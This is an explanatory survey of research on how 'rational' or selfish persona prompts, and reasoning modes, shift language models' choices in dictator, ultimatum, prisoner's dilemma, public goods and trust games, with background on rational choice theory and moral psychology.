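# How "purely rational agent" personas change language model behavior in games and ethics

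## Economic games, system prompts and personas

A persona prompt tells a language model who to be or what to care about. Developers and researchers often use economic terms in these prompts, telling the model to act as a rational agent, a self-interested player, an unemotional decision maker or a profit maximizer. Researchers mostly study how this wording affects a model's choices by using economic games, which are short decision problems with fixed rules and stated sums of money. Economists devised these games to study how people weigh their own gain against other people's.

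In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to divide $100 between itself and an anonymous stranger. With no persona, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average. Adding "You are a selfish decision maker" to the prompt lowered the share to 22.1%. Replacing "selfish" with "generous" raised it to 49.1%, slightly more than with no persona. A player who cared only about its own payoff would have given nothing, so the "selfish" prompt did not make the model act entirely selfishly.

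### The five games

The $100 problem is the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much of a sum to give to a recipient, who has no say. *Homo economicus*, the idealized economic agent that chooses consistently and cares only about its own payoff, keeps all $100. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments, people gave away about 28% on average, though more than a third gave nothing. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, researchers usually treat the gift as a measure of altruism. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) instead favors the explanation that dictators give because they find it uncomfortable to fall short of the social norm of an equal split.

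The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers the other player part of the $100, and the responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A payoff-maximizing responder takes $1 over nothing, and a payoff-maximizing proposer who foresees this offers $1. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that human proposers offer 40% on average and that responders reject 16% of offers. According to the review of human evidence in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), rejections are common when offers fall below 20% of the total, so many responders will pay to punish a split they find unfair. Proposers offer more than dictators give, which suggests that they expect such rejections and are generous partly out of caution.

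In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, $1 instead of nothing if the other defects), so two payoff maximizers both defect and earn $1 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, even though both would have earned $3 by cooperating.

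People cooperate far more often than the *Homo economicus* model predicts. The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which players give up some of their own payoff to help the others. It averaged 47.4% across the 37 studies in David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis but ranged from 5% to 96.9%, so no single human figure can serve as the benchmark for a model. The rate depends partly on the partner and the payoffs. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 57% of participants cooperated with another person, but 49% did when an AI made the other player's choice. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the payoffs in three experiments with 1,993 participants. Their most robust finding was that cooperation rises as mutual cooperation pays more relative to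 mutual defection, whereas *Homo economicus* would defect in every version.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In a version with four players, each has $20 and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a payoff maximizer puts in nothing, although all four would finish with $40 if everyone put in everything. People typically contribute well above zero but less than the full amount that would make the group richest.

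In the trust game, an investor with $10 may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. A payoff-maximizing trustee returns nothing, and an investor who expects that sends nothing. Yet in the original 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, recounted in Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), 30 of 32 investors sent money, $5.16 on average. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* points out that many people seem to expect trustees to reciprocate, and an investor who expects this can send money out of self-interest rather than kindness. Only the dictator game removes such calculation, which is one reason it is used so often in work on selfish and generous personas.

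Economists commonly call the payoff-maximizing choice in these games "rational." The label implies self-interest as well as consistency, although the two are separate.

### System prompts and persona prompts

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user speaks to it. In a commercial product, it might set the assistant's name, tone, tasks and what it must refuse. A persona prompt can be part of the system prompt or come later, at the start of the task. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, edited the system prompt, using sentences such as "I want you to act as a mathematician". Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, placed theirs before the description of the game, including one that read "You only care about your own payoff".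 A rational-agent persona is a persona prompt that describes the model as rational, optimizing, logical or unemotional. The exact wording varies between studies, and the results often depend on it.

A system prompt that assigns a persona changes the model's input but not its weights. The weights are the billions of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The model takes in all the text so far, including the system prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a number or a piece of one). A different instruction in the system prompt changes the model's internal activity and therefore these probabilities.

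Zhang and colleagues measured giving from the model's token probabilities. They took the ten most probable next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts of money, and averaged them, weighted by probability. If a model put 60% on "50" and 40% on "0", its score would be $30. The drop from 46.4% to 22.1% therefore reflects a shift in the distribution of possible answers.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the shift inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can more easily interpret. They ran two prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish", checked the result against eight rewordings, and kept the 2,048 features that separated the two conditions most strongly and consistently. These made up 0.024% of all features and peaked around layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. The researchers then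 copied the activity of chosen features from one condition into the other without changing the prompt. Under the "generous" prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when they swapped in the "selfish" values of the features that were more active on multi-step reasoning tasks. It fell by 0.6 points when they instead swapped the same number of features, chosen at random from candidates outside the classified groups.

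Another test used no persona. Zhang and colleagues built a control vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, from the differences between the two conditions. While the model ran, they changed the internal state *h* at each layer to *h* + α*f*, where *f* is the vector and α sets the strength and sign of the push. With a neutral prompt in the trust game, the model as investor sent 16.4% of its money. A push toward "generous" (α = 1) raised this to 43.2%, and a push toward "selfish" (α = −1) lowered it to 2.8%. The same vector hardly changed the model's answers to three short numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing.

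So the persona word seems to act on something fairly specific that the model reuses across games. But Llama-3.1-8B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their features may capture only part of the process even in this model.

Personas also affect model behavior outside games. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Marco Polignano and colleagues gave an Italian-language model system prompts for several personas, including a neutral assistant, a political figure and a pirate. The persona changed the model's style of reasoning, its arithmetic and its claims about its identity. The pirate sometimes came close to the right square root, while the model's default persona had the largest error.

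How often a persona changes a model's choices depends on the game and the persona. Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas, based on either occupations or traits such as gender, age and education, on four models in five game roles. In 35.7% of the 280 comparisons, the model chose significantly differently than it did without a persona. Occupations had an effect more often (48.3%) than the other traits (26.3%). Personas affected responders in the ultimatum game most often (51.8%) and contributors in the public goods game least often (12.5%).

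But Wang and colleagues also found that a more mundane change, from a free answer to a list of options, significantly altered the results in 11 of the 20 comparisons they ran on it. Someone who compares a persona in one study with a baseline from another may well be measuring the effect of the answer format. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a one-word contrast. Experiments that change only the persona deserve more weight.

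### Why researchers run these experiments

Some researchers want to use language models as a cheap substitute for human subjects. Horton and colleagues argue that a language model, trained on vast amounts of human writing, is an implicit model of humans, which they call *Homo silicus*. An economist can give it a budget, preferences and a situation, and see what it does. In a 1986 survey, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues put this question to GPT-4, varying the persona's politics from socialist to libertarian and the size of the price rise. Left-leaning personas judged the shop more harshly, and larger rises generally drew more disapproval.

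A persona suits this purpose if it makes the model resemble some kind of person, and a mixture of personas can do better than any one. Horton and colleagues mixed self-interested, fairness-minded and efficiency-minded personas in the proportions that best matched human choices in simple dictator games. In a set of two-stage games not used for the fitting, the mixture had about half the squared error of the same models without personas (0.094 against 0.182). They still regard such results as a pilot for experiments on real people, which provide the deciding evidence.

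Other researchers study the model itself. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) call for a "behavioural science for machines" that uses games to reveal a model's dispositions, much as researchers do with people. A persona is usually unhelpful for this purpose because it hides the dispositions they want to measure. Wang and colleagues advise leaving personas out unless the research question needs them. Underlying dispositions differ a lot between models. Of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, four were consistently more generous than human proposers and two were consistently less generous.

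The remaining purpose is to predict what deployed agents will do. Here the persona is part of what is being studied, because an agent that buys, sells or negotiates for a company does so under a system prompt. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates this purpose from simulation. In most of its game tasks, a model predicts what human players chose. In a separate task, the model plays to win against recorded human play by naming the number closest to two-thirds of the group's average. A model that imitates people faithfully would also imitate their mistakes, so a good score on simulation does not guarantee good play.

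An agent's persona also affects the people who play with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with other students or with AI agents. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other. Agents that acted fairly overcame this penalty, but selfish and altruistic agents did not. Telling an agent to act in its own interest may therefore make people cooperate with it less.

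In nearly all of this work, the model's own payoffs are imaginary. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published studies and found that four described a hypothetical payment to the model, six left payment out, and two included it for only some tasks. A language model cannot be paid the way a student can. This difference shows in how people and models respond to higher stakes. In a 2011 experiment in northeast India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues had people play the ultimatum game for real sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Proposers offered a smaller share as the sum rose. When Polachek and colleagues gave ten models closely matched instructions, only one model's offers fell steadily as the stakes rose.

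A model playing for 20,000 rupees doesn't receive any money. If it keeps the whole $100 in a dictator game, the choice is evidence of how it acts in the role the prompt describes, not that it wanted the money. The missing stake matters less for predicting how deployed agents behave, because an agent that negotiates for a company has no stake of its own either, even though the money it gives away or keeps is real.

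## What "purely rational" can mean

Telling a model to be "purely rational" could mean asking it to choose consistently, act in its own interest, decide without emotion, or consider only consequences. These are separate properties, and a model that acted on one would often choose differently from a model that acted on another. People conflate them in everyday speech, and the economists' *Homo economicus* combines at least two.

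### Four separate properties

An agent chooses consistently if it can compare any two options and its preferences are transitive, which means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could lose money without limit. Holding A, they would pay a cent to swap it for C, another to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, leaving them with A again and three cents poorer each time. A utility function, which scores options by how much an agent prefers them, can represent any consistent ranking of a finite list of options. The ranking can be anything. An agent that always wants less money than its neighbor is as consistent as one that always wants more.

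A self-interested agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when its own payoff is higher, whatever anyone else receives. An unemotional agent decides without anger, guilt, fear or sympathy, but it could have any goal.

Consequentialism is the view that only consequences matter. A consequentialist judges lying, breaking a promise or killing only by its results. The best-known version, utilitarianism, measures results by everyone's total welfare and gives each person equal weight. An egoist who considers only the results for themselves is also a consequentialist, so consequentialism doesn't by itself specify whose welfare matters.

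Four imaginary agents, each with exactly one of these properties, show that none implies another. A donor ranks her options consistently, but she gives a tenth of her income to the poor out of affection and would keep her promise to do so even if breaking it did more good. An embezzler wants only his own gain, but he steals in fits of greed and panic, trades what he stole away and back again at a loss, and believes that theft is wrong whatever its consequences. A program that chooses at random has no emotions, but it also has no preferences, no self-interest and no regard for consequences. A relief worker judges every act by the lives it saves, but she weeps over her decisions, spends her own savings on relief, and favors whichever disaster she saw last, so her priorities are inconsistent from day to day.

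Self-interest and self-control may still go together in practice, which would help explain why people confuse them. *Scientists go looking for an actual 'Homo economicus'* (Dolan, 2014) describes a study in which Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had 446 adults from the Tokyo suburbs play several dictator games and prisoner's dilemmas. Thirty-one of them, or 7%, kept all their money every time. They scored higher on intelligence than the other groups and were less impulsive than even the group that cooperated. But the cooperators also behaved consistently across the games.

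### Two consistent dictators

A widely used formula makes the gap between consistency and self-interest exact. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share in some experiments and behave ruthlessly in others. They kept the usual assumption that players are rational and changed only what some players want. In a game between two people, a player who receives *x* while the other receives *y* has the utility

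*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The player values their own money but dislikes inequality. The weight α sets how much they mind being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. When both are zero, the formula describes *Homo economicus*.

Now let a dictator divide $1 and give away a share *p* of at most one half. The dictator has 1 − *p*, the recipient has *p*, and the dictator is ahead by 1 − 2*p*. The α term drops out, leaving

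*U* = (1 − *p*) − β(1 − 2*p*) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)*p*.

Each extra cent given away therefore changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1 cents. Below β = 0.5 that number is negative, and the best choice is to give nothing. Above 0.5 it is positive, and the best choice is an equal split. (Giving more than half never helps, because the dictator would then have less money and also be behind.)

| Weight on being ahead (β) | Utility of keeping everything | Utility of giving a quarter | Utility of an equal split |
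|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The dictator with β = 0.4 keeps the whole dollar even though it dislikes being ahead, while the dictator with β = 1.5 gives half away. Both rank every option consistently and pick the one they rank highest, so if rationality requires only consistency, neither is more rational than the other.

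A β of 1.5 is extreme, because a player with a β above 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this very implausible and assume that β is below 1. The example also works with β = 0.6, which still makes an equal split best. A more serious weakness is that the formula is linear in *p*, so it predicts gifts of either nothing or half (except at exactly β = 0.5, where every gift is equally good). Many real dictators give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that some people's dislike of being ahead must be nonlinear. Researchers now fit the same two weights to the choices of language models.

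The other weight, α, matters in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts $3 out of $10 ends up $4 behind the proposer and has a utility of 3 − 4α. Rejecting the offer leaves both players with nothing, for a utility of zero. A responder with α above 0.75 therefore prefers to reject, which conflicts with self-interest but is consistent with their own preferences.

### When the agent is the one to die

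*Homo economicus* and a strict utilitarian both choose consistently, look only at outcomes, and need no feelings. They are easy to confuse in stories about "cold" reasoning, particularly when the person who might be sacrificed is someone other than the agent.

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers, and the agent can stop it only by stepping in front of it. A utilitarian would step forward, because its own life counts as one among six. *Homo economicus* would stay where it is, since strangers' lives add nothing to its payoff, however many are at risk. If the agent could instead stop the trolley by pushing a bystander in front of it, the utilitarian would push for the same reason. *Homo economicus* would have no stake in the outcome, so a payment of even a dollar would decide whether it pushed.

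Psychologists measure acceptance of instrumental harm (harming someone as a means to a better overall result) separately from impartial beneficence (giving everyone's welfare equal weight, even when this requires self-sacrifice). A model's approval of sacrificing one stranger to save five therefore doesn't show that it is selfish or that it cares about everyone equally.

The two agents also make different choices about money. In the prisoner's dilemma described above, *Homo economicus* defects. A utilitarian who values every dollar equally cooperates whatever the other player does, because cooperating raises the joint total from $5 to $6 if the other player cooperates and from $2 to $5 if the other player defects.

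### Sen's rational fool

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the way economic theory moves from consistency to self-interest. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he pointed out that the theory uses a single ranking of outcomes to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up what they think ought to happen, and describe what they actually do. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions might never contradict themselves but "must be a bit of a fool", and he described purely economic man as "close to being a social moron".

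Sen's main example of what the single ranking leaves out is commitment, which he contrasts with sympathy. If news of torture makes you feel sick and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and stopping it improves your own welfare. If the news leaves you no worse off but you act because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment. Your choice then no longer reflects your own welfare, and a ranking that has to represent both can't show the difference. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings, as smokers do when they wish they enjoyed smoking less.

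Economists reply that a utility function can contain any preference. Gary Becker and others extended it well beyond a person's own consumption, and the inequality terms in Fehr and Schmidt's formula do the same. On this view, rational choice theory requires only that people consistently pursue whatever they care about, whether or not it is selfish.

Sen's first answer is that if whatever a person consistently chooses counts as their self-interest, the claim that people are self-interested can't be false. The abstract of *Rational fools* calls this "definitional egoism" and describes it as nothing more than internal consistency. His later answer, in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), is that Becker broadened the content of self-interest but still treated rationality as its exclusive pursuit. He argues that people can have good reasons to pursue other objectives,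 and can follow rules that go beyond pursuing any goals of their own. According to Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Sen concluded in the 2000s that an extended version of the orthodox theory could accommodate sympathy, which leaves commitment as the point of dispute.

The economists' reply successfully defends the mathematics, but a utility function that can contain anything predicts nothing until someone specifies what it contains. Telling an agent to "maximize your utility" therefore only means telling it to do what it already prefers. Sen wrote in *Rational Fools* that none of his criticisms depended on the definition of rationality. He was criticizing the assumption that people pursue self-interest in every act.

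### Playing against a copy

Even a utility function based only on the agent's own money doesn't determine how the agent should play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

The usual argument for defecting is based on dominance. Defecting pays more whatever the copy does, just as it would against any other player, and the agent's choice can't cause the copy to choose differently. If *r* is the probability that the copy cooperates, defecting earns 5*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*r* dollars on average and cooperating earns 3*r*, so defecting earns 1 + *r* dollars more for every value of *r*.

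Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought this was a mistake. In a 1983 column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he described writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose C or D as their single move against all nineteen others. The payoffs were the same as above, and he told everyone to get as much money for themselves as possible. Hofstadter reasoned that if the problem has a logical answer, every rational player will reach it, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39. Then either everyone cooperates and earns $57 each, or everyone defects and earns $19 each, so a player who wants money should cooperate. He called players who reason this way, and who count on the others to do the same, "superrational".

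Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Several defectors gave the dominance argument almost word for word. One said that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the other moves as fixed. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

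The disagreement is about which probability to use in the calculation. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its act causes, so it defects. Under evidential decision theory, it counts what it should expect to happen given that it acts in a certain way. If *q* is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating earns 3*q* dollars on average and defecting earns 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better once *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Against a perfect copy, *q* is 1, so cooperating earns $3 and defecting earns $1.

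Hofstadter's friends were not copies of one another, and a friend who doubted the other nineteen had a sensible reason to defect. His argument is much stronger for software. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two AI agents may use the same module to make decisions. Exact copies are still rare, since the agents would need to share the underlying model, its numerical compression, the surrounding software and the prompt.

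Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision maker whose choice it couldn't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

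The percentages are rough because each decision was sampled only ten times, and the models' written reasoning is more informative. In it, the models treated their own payoff as important in every setting, made superrational arguments more often as similarity rose, and mostly showed no concern for joint welfare. They seem to have cooperated largely because they judged it to be the profitable choice, whereas *Homo moralis* would cooperate because it values acting as it would want everyone to act. A cooperative move therefore doesn't prove that a model has ignored an instruction to be self-interested, and two models can follow the same instruction competently and still disagree.

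### When brain damage blunts emotion

The closest evidence of how a person would choose without feelings comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps generate emotions, especially social ones such as compassion, shame and guilt.

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients who had acquired prefrontal damage on both sides of the brain as adults with twelve healthy people and twelve people with brain damage elsewhere. The six had generally intact intellect but little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, and an impaired skin response to disturbing pictures. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a proposed action. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven involved "impersonal" harm, such as diverting a runaway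 boxcar toward one person to save five, and 21 involved "personal" harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The patients answered normally on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. They differed from the comparison groups on 13 "high-conflict" personal scenarios, in which directly harming one person would save others and the comparison groups disagreed among themselves. The patients' odds of approving the harm in these scenarios were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the group with other brain damage. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six patients, but the direction was the same in all 13 scenarios. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several later patient studies with the same pattern.

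The remaining eight personal scenarios involve harming someone for selfish reasons, such as a parent abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients rejected every such action, as did the comparison groups. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary rules against harming people and in favor of saving more lives, but lacked the emotional reaction that normally weighs against the harm when those rules conflict. Blunted social emotion made them readier to approve of a sacrifice for the greater good, but not of selfish harm.

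In Koenigs and Tranel (2007), *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, participants in an ultimatum game responded to 22 proposers who each offered a split of $10. Patients with ventromedial damage rejected more offers than the comparison groups at each of the most unfair splits, which left the responder $3, $2 or $1. If these patients were simply colder calculators, they should have accepted low offers, since a little money is better than none. "Irrational" in the title refers to turning down money, but by Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who strongly dislikes getting less than the proposer could consistently do so.

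*The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review of this research, concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both results, and notes that the ultimatum game involved real money while the dilemmas asked only what somebody ought to do. Koenigs and colleagues propose that the damage blunts concern for others but also weakens control over frustration, so a patient can feel little guilt about a hypothetical victim and still lose their temper at an insulting offer. This explanation fits both findings, though the researchers proposed it after seeing them. It also means that "unemotional" is a poor description of these patients.

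In games that depend on guilt rather than anger, they do behave more selfishly. Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients*, had six patients play dictator, ultimatum and trust games and fitted a model with separate weights for guilt and envy, which correspond closely to β and α. The patients gave less than the comparison group and were less trustworthy, and the fitted weights indicated that they were insensitive to guilt. Their expectations of other people were normal.

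Ventromedial frontal damage affects consistency less than generosity. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) asked patients to choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more from one occasion to the next than other people's did. But once the researchers allowed for that variability, they found no sign of circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

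## How models play when given no persona

Researchers need to know how a model plays without a persona to measure what the persona changes. Models play so differently without a persona that an instruction to be selfish could greatly change how one model plays but barely affect another.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with no persona. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, described the other player as a person or an AI, and had the model play for itself or advise a human player. As responder, the model named the lowest share worth accepting. They ran each combination 50 times.

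| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People offer about 40% on average. Araujo and Uhlig call the pattern closest to *Homo economicus* "Spock mode", after the strictly logical *Star Trek* character. In this mode the model keeps almost everything as proposer and accepts almost anything as responder. In "human mode" it makes fair offers and rejects low ones, and in "altruistic mode" it gives away well over half. Averaged over all conditions, only GPT-5 mini came close to Spock mode in both roles.

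A single model's offers can vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a human, although the two prompts differ in little more than whether "you" or "I" have the money. That gap of about 70 percentage points compares with 24 points in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the word "selfish" lowered a smaller Llama model's gift in the dictator game.

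The size of the sum also affected offers, although in theory the best percentage to offer is the same for $10 as for $10,000. Each tenfold increase cut the small Llama model's offer by about 13 percentage points and the larger one's by 9. It raised Gemma's by 6 and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged.

Although Spock mode is the textbook answer, it doesn't earn the most money from people, because they often reject low offers. To estimate what proposers would earn, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts offers of 25% or more. When GPT-5 mini advised a human with $10 to split with another human, it proposed giving away about 3.5%. Across all four sums, its advice to humans splitting money with other humans would have lost about 92% of what a 25% offer would have earned. To maximize profit, a proposer has to check whether the responder cares only about money.

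Altruistic mode doesn't necessarily come from altruism either. The models often justified generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral, advising a human who faced an AI, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely. Other answers wrongly called a generous split a Nash equilibrium. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a written rationale doesn't reliably reveal how a model reached its offer. Still, the possibility that generosity is strategic matters for work on personas, because a "rational" persona that lowered Mistral's offer might have made the model less kind or just better at bargaining.

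The method of collecting answers can also change the baseline. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on 121 two-player games that more than 500 people had already played. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B only for the label of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. After they guided it through reasoning steps and used a second model to filter out illogical answers, its choices closely resembled the human ones. Under the same procedure, Qwen2.5-7B followed the Nash equilibrium instead. The filter gives cleaner data but discards answers that a deployed agent would have acted on.

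### Reasoning models give less

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four models with their reasoning counterparts in six games, running each game 100 times per model. They took the phrase in their title from a study in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public good. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret that finding.

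| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

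The reasoning version gave less in every pair of models and every game, but the size of the drop varied greatly. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without the extra reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated when using it.

The other three games measured willingness to punish. In one, the model sees a player take points from someone else and can give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. *Homo economicus* would never do this. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98% of runs and o1 in 59%, and in the Gemini pair the rate fell from 100% to 81%. DeepSeek-R1 instead punished more often than V3, in all 100 runs against V3's 95. As a responder in the ultimatum game, R1 also demanded 22% of the money, against V3's 10%. R1 thus refused to give up points to cooperate but, unlike a purely self-interested player, readily gave them up to punish.

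Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while the others contributed. GPT-4o then cooperated less and less, so adding more copies of o1 lowered the group's total.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a game that lets players enforce cooperation. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the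 18.3 that people had contributed in the original experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people had punished more often.

OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned longer, which fits poorly with the title's claim that reasoning is to blame. It averaged 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. However, the researchers ran the high setting only once, and 30% of the contributions in that run were five tokens or fewer.

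### Does longer reasoning act like a persona?

Some evidence suggests that reasoning at length has the same effect as telling a model to be rational. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, yet o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the single-round public goods decision into fifteen steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. In one five-step example, GPT-4o in effect gave itself a selfish instruction, since its final step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

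However, most of the comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models involve two separately trained models. Training o1 to reason longer, for example, may also have changed its dispositions. Li and Shirado ran a cleaner test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by switching extended thinking on and off, and its cooperation rates fell by only 4 and 6 points with thinking on. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found even smaller differences in repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it.

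Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gifts in the dictator game fell from 41% to 32% when it used reasoning. Giving money away obviously leaves the giver with less, so reasoning should barely affect this game if it only helps a model work out which choice pays best. Instead, it seems to have reduced the weight the model put on the recipient, as a selfish persona would.

A rational-agent persona could affect a model's play by making it calculate more or by changing whose payoff it counts. An experiment could separate these effects by running one model in four conditions, with and without the persona and with and without extended thinking. If the persona works mainly by making the model calculate, it should add little when the model is already thinking at length. If it changes whose payoff counts, it should reduce gifts in the dictator game even when the model answers immediately. Researchers could also tell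 the model to maximize the group's total payoff. Longer reasoning should then raise contributions if it only helps the model pursue its goal, and lower them if reasoning itself favors self-interest.

Experiments by Kundu and colleagues on similar opponents partly test whether longer reasoning makes models defect. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The six models that always cooperated at 100% similarity began doing so somewhere between 60% and 80%. With more reasoning effort, the models played closer to a formula in which cooperating is profitable if the other player is similar enough. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always push a model toward defection, and here it seems to have helped models pursue their own payoff.

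Some of this cooperation was poorly calculated. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on coin tosses or die rolls, which don't help predict the other player's choice.

### One round or ten

Recent models seem to defect by default in single-round games. *CoopEval* (2026) tested four social dilemmas without repetition, reputation or any other mechanism that supports cooperation, and modern models consistently defected, most often 100% of the time.

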